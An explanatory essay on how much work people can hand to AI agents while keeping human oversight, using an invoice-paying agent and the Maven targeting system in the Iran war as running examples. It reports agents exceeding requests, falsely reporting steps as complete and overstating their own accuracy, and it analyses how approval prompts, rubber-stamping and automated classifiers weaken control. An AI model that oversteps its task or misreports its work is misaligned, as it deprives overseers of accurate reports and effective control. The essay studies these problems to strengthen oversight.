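# Delegating to Autonomous AI Agents: Where Assistance Ends and Human Oversight Is Lost

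## What a person hands over when an AI agent acts for them

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) run in a loop with tools, so that it can choose and carry out actions as well as write text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a file editor or a connection to a bank account. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and delegation means giving the agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it.

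People have long delegated work to employees and brokers, and more recently to machines. Earlier automated systems carried out a fixed set of actions in an order their designers had set. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents have far more discretion because they take vague requests in everyday language. People who delegate to an agent have to work out how much they can hand over and still keep human oversight, which here means a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the agent does.

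### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and says the same loop is central to every agent.

Suppose a small firm receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a month and has an agent to read, check and pay them. The owner types "clear the unpaid invoices". The harness puts that sentence into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the owner or a request to run a tool, such as a search of the accounts mailbox. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The prompt now contains a list of invoices, and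 the model's next requests might be to open an attachment, look up the matching purchase order, compare the supplier's bank details with last month's and submit a payment. This continues until the model returns only a message, such as "46 invoices paid, two left for you to look at". Bolin calls everything from the owner's instruction to that message one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

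Bolin points out that a programming agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. For the invoice agent, it is the money that has left the bank. The agent's closing message is easy to mistake for this work. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools, which does not prove that the invoices are in order. Agents do check their results. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its rival programming agent, lists verification as a phase alongside gathering context and taking action. But the model also determines how much verification a task gets.

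The model's working memory is also limited. The model has only the information about the job that the prompt contains, and the prompt has to fit inside the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. When a long job fills the window, the harness compacts the record, replacing it with something shorter, and continues. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear at this point, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads every session. For example, if the owner wrote in the opening message that a changed bank account always means a phone call to the supplier, that rule may be shortened to part of a phrase or lost entirely after two hundred invoices. In Codex, the owner can't read the whole compacted record because part of it is encrypted.

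Some harnesses also include a tool that lets an agent create and instruct other agents, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only a summary, which saves space in the first agent's context window. If the invoice agent sends a sub-agent to read 200 scanned invoices, it receives only the sub-agent's account of the scans.

A tool call is only a request until the harness runs it, so a person can step in before anything happens. An approval prompt asks someone to allow one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's manual mode, in which most users started until this summer, shows one before file edits and operating system commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. For users who keep that default, an automated reviewer,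 in this case an AI classifier, now allows or blocks each action in their place, partly because people who face many prompts stop reading them (approval fatigue). The agent can still ask the user about an action that the classifier has blocked, but the harness itself returns to approval prompts only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its other apps.

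### What the instruction leaves open

Mittal and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task to an agent unavoidably hand over more than the labor, because nobody writes out in full how to do a task. An owner who types "clear the unpaid invoices" may have only an afternoon of tedious typing in mind, but the agent also interprets the request, plans the work, chooses the actions and decides how to report them.

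The word "clear" could mean paying everything outstanding, or paying what is due and rejecting the rest. "Unpaid" may or may not include an invoice that the firm disputes, or one that falls due in six weeks. The agent settles these questions by acting on one reading, and unless it stops to ask, the owner may never learn that there was a choice. When planning, the agent also decides whether to match every invoice against an order or only the large ones, and whom to pay first if the account will not cover them all by Friday. It then sets the amount, date and destination of each payment. Afterwards, it can truthfully report "46 invoices paid" without mentioning that eleven of them had no purchase order.

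Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 for cases where this goes wrong. They left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough and kept those about its conduct, such as exceeding the request or falsely reporting a step as complete. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. The count is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because people post about what annoyed them, and the program that sorted the posts favoured precision and missed about a third of the cases in a validation sample. A follow-up with 73 experienced users is more useful to the invoice firm. They rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, not measurements of what people miss, but they suggest that an owner who reads only the closing message may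 overlook the most serious failures.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and agents divide decisions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to around ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Instructions from users with more expertise in the subject led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices.

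Having people mostly decide what to do while the agent decides how to do it seems sensible, but it is less reassuring for payments. The percentages count all decisions equally, so choosing which file to open and choosing which bank account to credit could each count as one decision about execution. The study also left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, where people presumably make a smaller share of the decisions. Even with someone present, the agent made nearly a third of the decisions about what to do.

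### Four stages of automation

A single level of automation describes the invoice agent poorly, because a system can automate some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. A direct debit makes payments fully automatically but does no analysis. A spam filter that only labels messages does plenty of analysis but leaves the deleting to its user.

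The firm could set up its agent in one of three ways. In the first, the agent drafts payments and the bookkeeper sends them from the bank's website. In the second, the agent prepares each payment and sends it once the bookkeeper approves it at a prompt. In the third, the agent makes payments without asking the bookkeeper. In all three, the agent can create sub-agents, for instance to read scans or chase missing purchase orders.

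| Stage | Drafts payments | Pays after approval | Pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing it | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Deciding | Agent proposes, bookkeeper decides | Agent chooses, bookkeeper allows or blocks | Agent |
| Acting | Bookkeeper | Agent | Agent |

The top two rows do not change. Even an agent that only drafts has already read the emails, picked out the figures and matched them to orders. If it overlooked a credit note that arrived in a separate message, the draft will show the full amount and look normal. The bookkeeper still makes the decision, but it rests on automated stages that the bookkeeper may never see. Parasuraman and colleagues made the effect on human performance their main test of a design, ahead of the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors, because automation changes what people do as well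 as replacing some of it. At the invoice firm, for example, a thousand invoices a month is nearly fifty every working day. At a minute each, approving them takes about seventeen hours a month, and the bookkeeper's job is now to inspect the agent's work.

Two of the things that Mittal and colleagues list, interpreting the request and reporting, have no stage of their own in the older scheme. The designer of a conventional system would have settled how to interpret the request beforehand. An agent does both anew on every run.

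Its place on the scales can also shift quickly. In Claude Code, a keystroke switches between permission modes. Within organisations the change may be slower and more deliberate. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a manager at the company who set several agents to work on a backlog of programming tasks. At first people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed a human. Then they taught the agents to raise such decisions themselves, and over time the manager gave them more complex work and less guidance. By then the agents had also taken over part of the choice about when to involve a person. Anthropic, which sells the product, presents this as a success, and it may well have been one.

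### How much people already delegate

Better figures exist for AI use in general than for agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports from a nationally representative survey that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce size. Two thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to augment tasks. But a firm whose bookkeeper approves fifty AI actions a day with little review could honestly give the same answer.

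Most figures on agents come from the companies that sell them and from the technology trade. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey found that workplace use of agents had risen sharply in a year, while most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated those durations. Because one large request is enough to count a user, the figures show how many people have tried delegating large tasks, not how often they do. The number of individual users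 who are not software developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025, but OpenAI does not give the starting number.

Most stretches of unattended work are still short. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was among the longest turns. The cutoff for the top 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. Running several agents at once lets people delegate even more work. By June, the top 1% of OpenAI's internal users by usage regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

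How much people hand over depends on habit as well as the agent's capability. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures predate the August change of default, so the share of actions that no person approves is probably higher now.

The same study found that only 0.8% of agent actions on Anthropic's platform for outside developers appeared irreversible, and that 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. But nearly half of the agent actions were in software engineering, where a bad edit can usually be undone, and no more than a few per cent were in finance. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and a transfer to the wrong bank account can be similarly hard to reverse.

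## Telling an agent that assists judgement from one that replaces it

Anthropic found that 73% of agent actions seemed to have a human involved in some way, but the kind of involvement could vary widely. At the invoice firm, one bookkeeper might compare every bill with its order, while another approves fifty bills in a morning without checking them. An agent assists a person's judgement if the person still makes the decision and has the time, information and power to decide differently. It replaces that judgement if its own choice takes effect without anyone having judged it. Other writers have drawn similar lines based on the user's role, who has effective control, or what happens to people's work. These approaches lead to different conclusions about the three versions of the invoice agent.

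### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each with a different role for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | The whole workflow; the agent helps on request and acts on its own suggestions only with approval |
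| 2 | Collaborator | Both | The user can edit the plan, share out tasks, change the agent's work and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | The user supplies missing passwords, helps when the agent is stuck and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

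The invoice agent that drafts payments is closest to level 2, because the bookkeeper can rewrite any draft and makes the payments personally. The version that pays after approval is at level 4. The version that pays alone reaches level 5 only if the owner can do nothing except read the log and switch it off, which Margaret Mitchell and other researchers think nobody should build. If it leaves two invoices for the owner to look at, it is still at level 4, because it turns to a person when it is stuck. So an agent that stops before every payment can share a level with one that stops only for a missing password, although they differ in which actions need approval.

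Feng and colleagues argue mainly that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can stop before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but works all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. At the invoice firm, the owner has to give the agent a new tool, the connection to the bank, before it can go from drafting to paying after approval. To let it pay without approval, the owner only has to remove the approval prompt, not add a tool or use a better model.

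Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make the choice visible to others. An outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the body would run its own tests. If the developer changed the tools or the environment, they would need to renew the certificate.

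The proposed way of measuring an agent's level of autonomy also partly measures its capability, which the level is meant to exclude. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add more human involvement each round until the agent reached a pass mark. An agent built to run alone but bad at its job would fail the first round and get a lower level than its design implies.

A certificate would also describe only the agent, so it couldn't show whether the bookkeeper judges a payment or approves it without thinking. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4 and accept that an agent needing only a simple approval can be about as risky as one needing none. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so the approver may not be a person.

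### Effective control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners adopted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), based on a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their actions. They argue that a person's presence in the process is not enough, because the person may be able to influence only the less important parts, or may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on.

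Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an invoice agent could have paid correctly for a year by recognising suppliers' names and layouts, only because no fraudster had yet sent a copy with a different account number. The owner's reason for paying is that the firm owes the money, and the agent does not track that reason. To track it, the agent would have to pay genuine invoices and withhold payment on false ones across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability,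 and think that how responsive a system has to be depends on what people use it for.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and why others may hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this understanding can be split between programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the invoice agent's vendor might know that the agent misses credit notes sent in separate emails, while the bookkeeper signs for the payments and believes that the agent catches them. If nobody else understands both, the payments are outside meaningful human control.

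This is the clearest disagreement with the five levels. The bookkeeper who answers the prompt is an approver, with a formal veto over every payment. But if the prompt shows only a name and an amount, and nobody at the firm understands how the agent arrived at them, the veto provides little control. The version that pays without asking could meet both conditions, because a person can exercise control well before the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate traffic lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it cannot deal safely with cyclists. An owner who knows the invoice agent's weaknesses could likewise confine it to regular bills from long-standing suppliers.

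Control in this sense does not rule out terrible decisions, since a weapon that carries out a commander's deliberately unlawful attack can meet both conditions. The conditions also apply to the system as a whole, so they are less useful for classifying individual decisions. The owner of the invoice agent may understand it well and accept responsibility for it, even though nobody considered the payment it made this morning.

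### The effect on work

Economists use "augment" and "automate" to describe what technology does to the value of people's labour. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, says AI augments people when it lets them do things they could not do before. Those people remain indispensable, so they keep their bargaining power. When AI automates work by copying what people already do, employers can manage without them. The trap is a society in which the owners of human-like machines hold most of the wealth and power, and everyone else depends on them and cannot change the arrangement. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, businesses and policymakers have too much incentive to automate, partly because the US taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

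Who makes the decisions doesn't always determine how an agent affects a person's work. With the drafting version, the bookkeeper still decides on every payment, but the agent does the reading and matching that used to fill most of the week, so the firm might cut the job to one day a week. With the version that pays alone, the bookkeeper stops deciding on payments but might start forecasting cash and negotiating with suppliers, which nobody at the firm had time for before. By Brynjolfsson's definition, the drafting version in this example is closer to automation and the version that pays alone to augmentation. He concedes in a footnote that the distinction can be "trickier in practice" than in theory.

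His argument does help explain how people lose the power to object. Someone with knowledge the firm cannot do without gets a say in its decisions as well as better pay. If only the agent knows the suppliers' histories, the bookkeeper may keep the right to refuse a payment but lack the standing to hold up a whole batch. Eventually, the bookkeeper may also know too little to see why a batch should be held up.

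### Maven and the war in Iran

In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the process. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, and human analysts check the labels. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that the software recommends, and order the strike. A language model, Anthropic's Claude at the time, lets users question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns across many detections.

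Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. In his account a person has the final say, as with the invoice agent that pays after approval. He also said that AI could cut work that once took hours or days down to seconds.

The 86-second figure is an average interval between targets, and it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. A hundred reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have given each target more than two hours. Twenty reviewers working the same way could have given each one just under half an hour. Twenty is a plausible number, since CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a team of about that size, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell with over 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Planners may also have approved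 some targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, still thinks the time was too short. He says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have very little time to review intelligence and that meaningful human control becomes harder to ensure.

CSIS, however, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse, because people can easily check the AI's labels. Drew Cukor, who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could leave them far more time to analyse it. Speed also helps aircrews under threat. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, cites a general who credited AI with getting warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of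 twenty or thirty minutes.

A commander can use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. CSIS puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven, so at least some of the time saved went to striking more targets. A business owner who buys an invoice agent faces the same choice. The bookkeeper can spend the saved hours checking odd bills, or the firm can double its orders without hiring a second bookkeeper.

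The first day's targets included an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military site, and the targeting data was years out of date. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed officials, who give differing accounts of the AI's role.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that sources blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. In September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, including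 overreliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that some military staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

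CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that people repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency". Reports also conflict over the role of the language model, Claude. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

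These accounts imply different failures. If staff relied on Maven for a warning it was not designed to give, they misunderstood the system and lacked information they needed. This would closely resemble the gap Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, with the military responsible for the strike and the supplier aware of the software's limits. If the alerts appeared and staff dismissed them, the staff had a reason to check and didn't. In either case, a person could have ordered the strike without anyone judging whether the building was still a military site.

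This kind of mistake predates AI, though AI may have made it faster. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. In 1988, long before systems like Maven, an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

### A working test

The owner of the invoice firm can check whether someone with the time, information, competence and power to change the outcome judged a particular decision before it became hard to undo. If so, the agent assisted that person's judgement; otherwise, it replaced human judgement.

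The same version of an agent can assist judgement on some payments and replace it on others. A minute at an approval prompt is probably enough for a phone bill that is close to last month's. It isn't enough for a payment to a supplier's new bank account, because the bookkeeper has to call the supplier, on a number the firm already had, before the money leaves. The bookkeeper also needs information beyond the agent's summary, which will repeat any mistake the agent has made. Competence includes knowing what the agent tends to miss. And a bookkeeper has little power to hold back a payment if the owner complains about every one that is late.

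The drafting version can also replace the bookkeeper's judgement. A bookkeeper who copies 46 amounts into the bank's website without opening an invoice has not judged whether any of them should be paid. Some decisions never reach a person. If the agent files a genuine bill as a duplicate, no draft or prompt appears, and the agent has decided not to pay the supplier.

Passing the test does not mean that the decision was right. People with plenty of time and information still make mistakes, and the firm can measure separately how many they catch. The test also does not show that a person should have made the decision. Feng and colleagues point out that users can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. The test does not replace legal standards for human involvement.

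This test is a matter of degree. No particular number of seconds turns a click into a judgement, and two reasonable owners could disagree about how much a bookkeeper needs to know. That makes the test a poor basis for labelling a whole product "human-controlled", but it is still useful for comparing arrangements. Ten unusual payments a day with the original documents attached will get better scrutiny than fifty with a one-line summary. Extra time cannot make up for missing information. A reviewer in the Minab case could have studied the old data all day without learning that the building was now a school. Where the answer is unclear, the owner can use the idea behind tracking and ask whether this reviewer would have stopped the payment if something had been wrong with it.

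A harder objection is that people can exercise judgement in advance. Burak Oktenli makes this argument in *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. In June 2025, seven US bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites in about 25 minutes. Planners, not the crews, had chosen the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs beforehand, with time to weigh the evidence. Oktenli thinks this was better than asking people to judge at machine speed, as in the 2026 campaign.

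Oktenli accepts that a few fixed sites, watched for years, are an easier problem than a long list of targets, and that no military can script everything. He wants to preserve a point, open to inspection, at which someone has to confirm that the data is still valid. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts in the Minab case, people could dismiss them and carry on, so the alerts did not force anyone to confirm the data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that control can come well before the action, but they doubt that following an approved procedure is enough, because a commander can complete every step and still not understand what the weapon will do.

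So the test has to count judgements about whole classes of decisions. Suppose the owner writes a rule to pay any bill under $500 if it matches an order and the supplier has used the same bank account for a year. The owner has judged many small payments at once, as long as the agent or other software checks the order and the account each time. Someone who types "clear the unpaid invoices" has not judged what to do about a disputed bill or a changed account.

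Even the better rule leaves some cases unsettled. A bill might come in 3% above its order because of a delivery charge, and the owner may never have considered whether that counts as a match. If the agent decides this without asking, perhaps differently from one bill to the next, it has replaced the owner's judgement about that payment, even though the owner wrote the policy.

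## Choosing which decisions to delegate and which to keep

A rule such as "pay any matching bill under $500" delegates a whole class of decisions. Before writing one, the owner has to work out which classes the agent can take and which a person should keep. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether the firm could undo it, how easily someone could check the result and how vague the goal is. It also depends on who else would bear the consequences and whether anyone has a right to a human decision.

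### What to look for in a decision

The agent uses the same tool call to pay $40 or $20,000, so the effort a payment takes is a poor guide to the possible loss. Large payments also attract criminals. In business email compromise, a fraudster typically imitates a supplier or takes over its mailbox, then asks the firm to pay into a new account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put reported losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025.

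A mistake does less harm if the firm can reverse it. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier can deduct the extra from next month's bill. Money sent to a fraudster is harder to recover, and IC3's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* tells victims to ask their bank for a recall or reversal as soon as they recognise the fraud. A payment is reversible in practice only if someone is likely to notice the error in time.

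Some parts of an invoice are easier to check than others. Anyone can check the addition in seconds, but finding out whether a consultant worked the thirty hours on the bill means asking people who were there. Some errors also come to light without a check. A supplier will complain if the agent forgets to pay, but may not if the agent overpays. Google DeepMind's framework for delegation also includes reversibility and ease of checking as factors.

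An agent is more likely to make mistakes when its goal is vague, such as "clear the unpaid invoices". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that even a very capable model cannot resolve such ambiguity without asking. A reviewer who doesn't know what the owner wanted will also struggle to spot a wrong guess.

An agent's mistake can harm people who never agreed to the delegation. If the agent wrongly marks a small supplier's bill as a duplicate, the firm keeps the money for another month and the supplier may be unable to pay its staff. An owner who counts only the firm's losses would consider this a minor mistake.

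Finally, some people have a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and provides for human intervention in some of the cases it allows. Suppose the agent rejects an employee's $60 expense claim as fraudulent, and the firm dismisses anyone who commits fraud. Even though the sum is small, someone should hear the employee's explanation and be able to accept it. Involving a person doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity.

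### When a review pays

Most of these properties fit into a simple calculation. Suppose an action has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action loses L. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. A review that blocks a fraction d of wrong actions saves p·d·L on average.

The review also has a cost, c, and the reviewer may block some good actions by mistake. If f is the chance of blocking a good action and V is that action's value, these mistakes cost (1 − p)·f·V on average, since 1 − p is the chance that the action was good. A review therefore pays if:

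p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V

Reversibility lowers L, vagueness raises p, and ease of checking affects c and d. The owner can choose to include other people's losses in L.

Suppose each review at the invoice firm costs $3, or about five minutes of the bookkeeper's time at $36 an hour. The bookkeeper catches half the wrong payments and never blocks a correct one, so d is 0.5 and f is 0. The table uses invented but plausible figures to compare three kinds of payment. It also shows what happens if the catch rate falls to 0.05.

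| Payment | Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Review saves, d = 0.5 | Review saves, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 0.005 | $40 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Invoice with no purchase order | 0.03 | $400 | $6 | $0.60 |
| Changed bank details | 0.02 | $20,000 | $200 | $20 |

Reviewing a routine invoice costs a firm $3 and prevents ten cents of losses on average, so the firm should let the agent pay these invoices and log each payment. When a payment is going to a changed bank account, the same $3 review prevents $200 of losses on average, so the agent should ask for approval before paying.

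The lower catch rate changes the answer only for invoices without a purchase order. Reviewing changed bank details still pays, but it leaves $380 of the original $400 expected loss, so the firm would do better to improve the review. IC3 recommends confirming changed account details through a second channel. If a phone call to the number already on file for the supplier costs $15 and catches 90% of the false requests, it reduces the expected loss by $360.

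Wrongly blocked payments can also make a review cost more than it saves. Suppose a supplier with a new account will release parts for a job worth $5,000 only if the firm pays today. A reviewer who blocks 5% of good payments would cost the firm an average of $245, more than the $200 the review saves. If the supplier would accept payment tomorrow, V is only the cost of a day's delay, and the review is worthwhile again.

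The reviews all use the same person's attention, but the calculation treats each one separately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one human. In this model, when an agent searches for missing information itself, the person has more capacity to help with the other tasks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also assumes that the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so d depends on how often the agent asks.

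Extra reviews can do harm if they lower the catch rate on the important ones. Suppose ten of the firm's thousand monthly payments go to changed accounts. Reviewing only those ten saves about $2,000. If reviewing all thousand lowers the bookkeeper's catch rate from 0.5 to 0.05, the ten important reviews save only $200. The other 990 cost nearly $3,000 and, if they are routine invoices, save about $10. These catch rates are assumptions, but the firm could measure its own by planting false invoices among the real ones.

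### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked a question, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

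Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between zero and one that measures how good it is for the user. Acting has one utility if the user wants the service and another if the user does not. Its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is. The program calculates the expected utility of doing nothing and of asking the user in the same way, then picks the option with the highest.

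For instance, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants one and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, since it interrupts the user but avoids a serious mistake. If q is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utilities are q for acting, 1 − q for doing nothing and 0.8 for asking. The program should do nothing when q is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%.

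These two thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else and asking a question has a utility of only 0.6, the program should ask only when the probability is between 40% and 60%. In LookOut, users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. In the off-switch game, a later model of whether an agent would let a person switch it off, the agent's decision also depends on how uncertain it is about what the person wants.

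Dong and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language model agents. They define the value of a question as how much the answer would improve the agent's final decision on average, and the agent should ask only if this outweighs the burden on the user. If the agent would pay a bill whatever the user replied, asking has no value. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

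An unwanted calendar window takes a moment to close, so LookOut could act on a guess. An agent that pays money needs a much higher confidence threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for an agent that can either act or refer the decision to a person. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a wrong action. This is the review inequality with a perfect reviewer (d = 1, f = 0). If a review costs $3, the agent would have to be 92.5% sure before making a payment that could lose $40, and 99.985% sure for one that could lose $20,000.

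### What the calculation leaves out

Agents are poor at judging how likely they are to succeed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, then asked each model whether to implement its prediction or refer it to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Their thresholds for acting also varied widely. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or refer at about 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91%. These models are now well behind the leading ones, but Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the same overconfidence in agents carrying out whole tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%.

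Better instructions help. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and referring 87% of the time, up from 65%. Kaddour and colleagues got their best-calibrated estimates by asking agents to look for bugs in the work. The invoice firm can also estimate p by checking a large random sample of past payments. Even 300 payments without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

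A rough estimate is often enough. If review catches half of all errors, a $3 review is worth its cost for routine invoices only once the error rate reaches 15%, while for changed bank details it is worth it at any rate above 0.03%. The owner's estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten in either case and still lead to the right choice. Only cases in between, such as invoices without a purchase order, need better data.

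Averages are a poor guide to losses that the firm could not survive. Suppose each payment carries a one-in-a-million chance of emptying a $400,000 account. A $3 review that catches half of these errors saves only 20 cents per payment on average, so it costs more than it saves. But at 12,000 payments a year, the firm faces roughly a 1.2% annual chance of ruin. An owner could reasonably refuse that risk, and would probably do better to cap what the agent can spend than to review every payment.

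Errors may also come in groups. If the agent misreads a supplier's new invoice layout, it may misread every invoice from that supplier. Once fraudsters learn that nobody reviews bills under $500, they have a reason to send bills for $499, and the old error rate no longer applies.

The calculation also cannot settle what the firm owes to other people. For the rejected expense claim, it might put the loss at $60, too little to justify a review. Adding a large penalty for unfairness would change the result, but it would also imply that enough savings could justify ignoring the employee. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to agents that can also offer help the user is free to reject, similarly argues that a benefit, however large, cannot make up for a lack of permission. The owner should first set aside the decisions a person has to make and the actions the agent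 may not take, then use the calculation for the rest.

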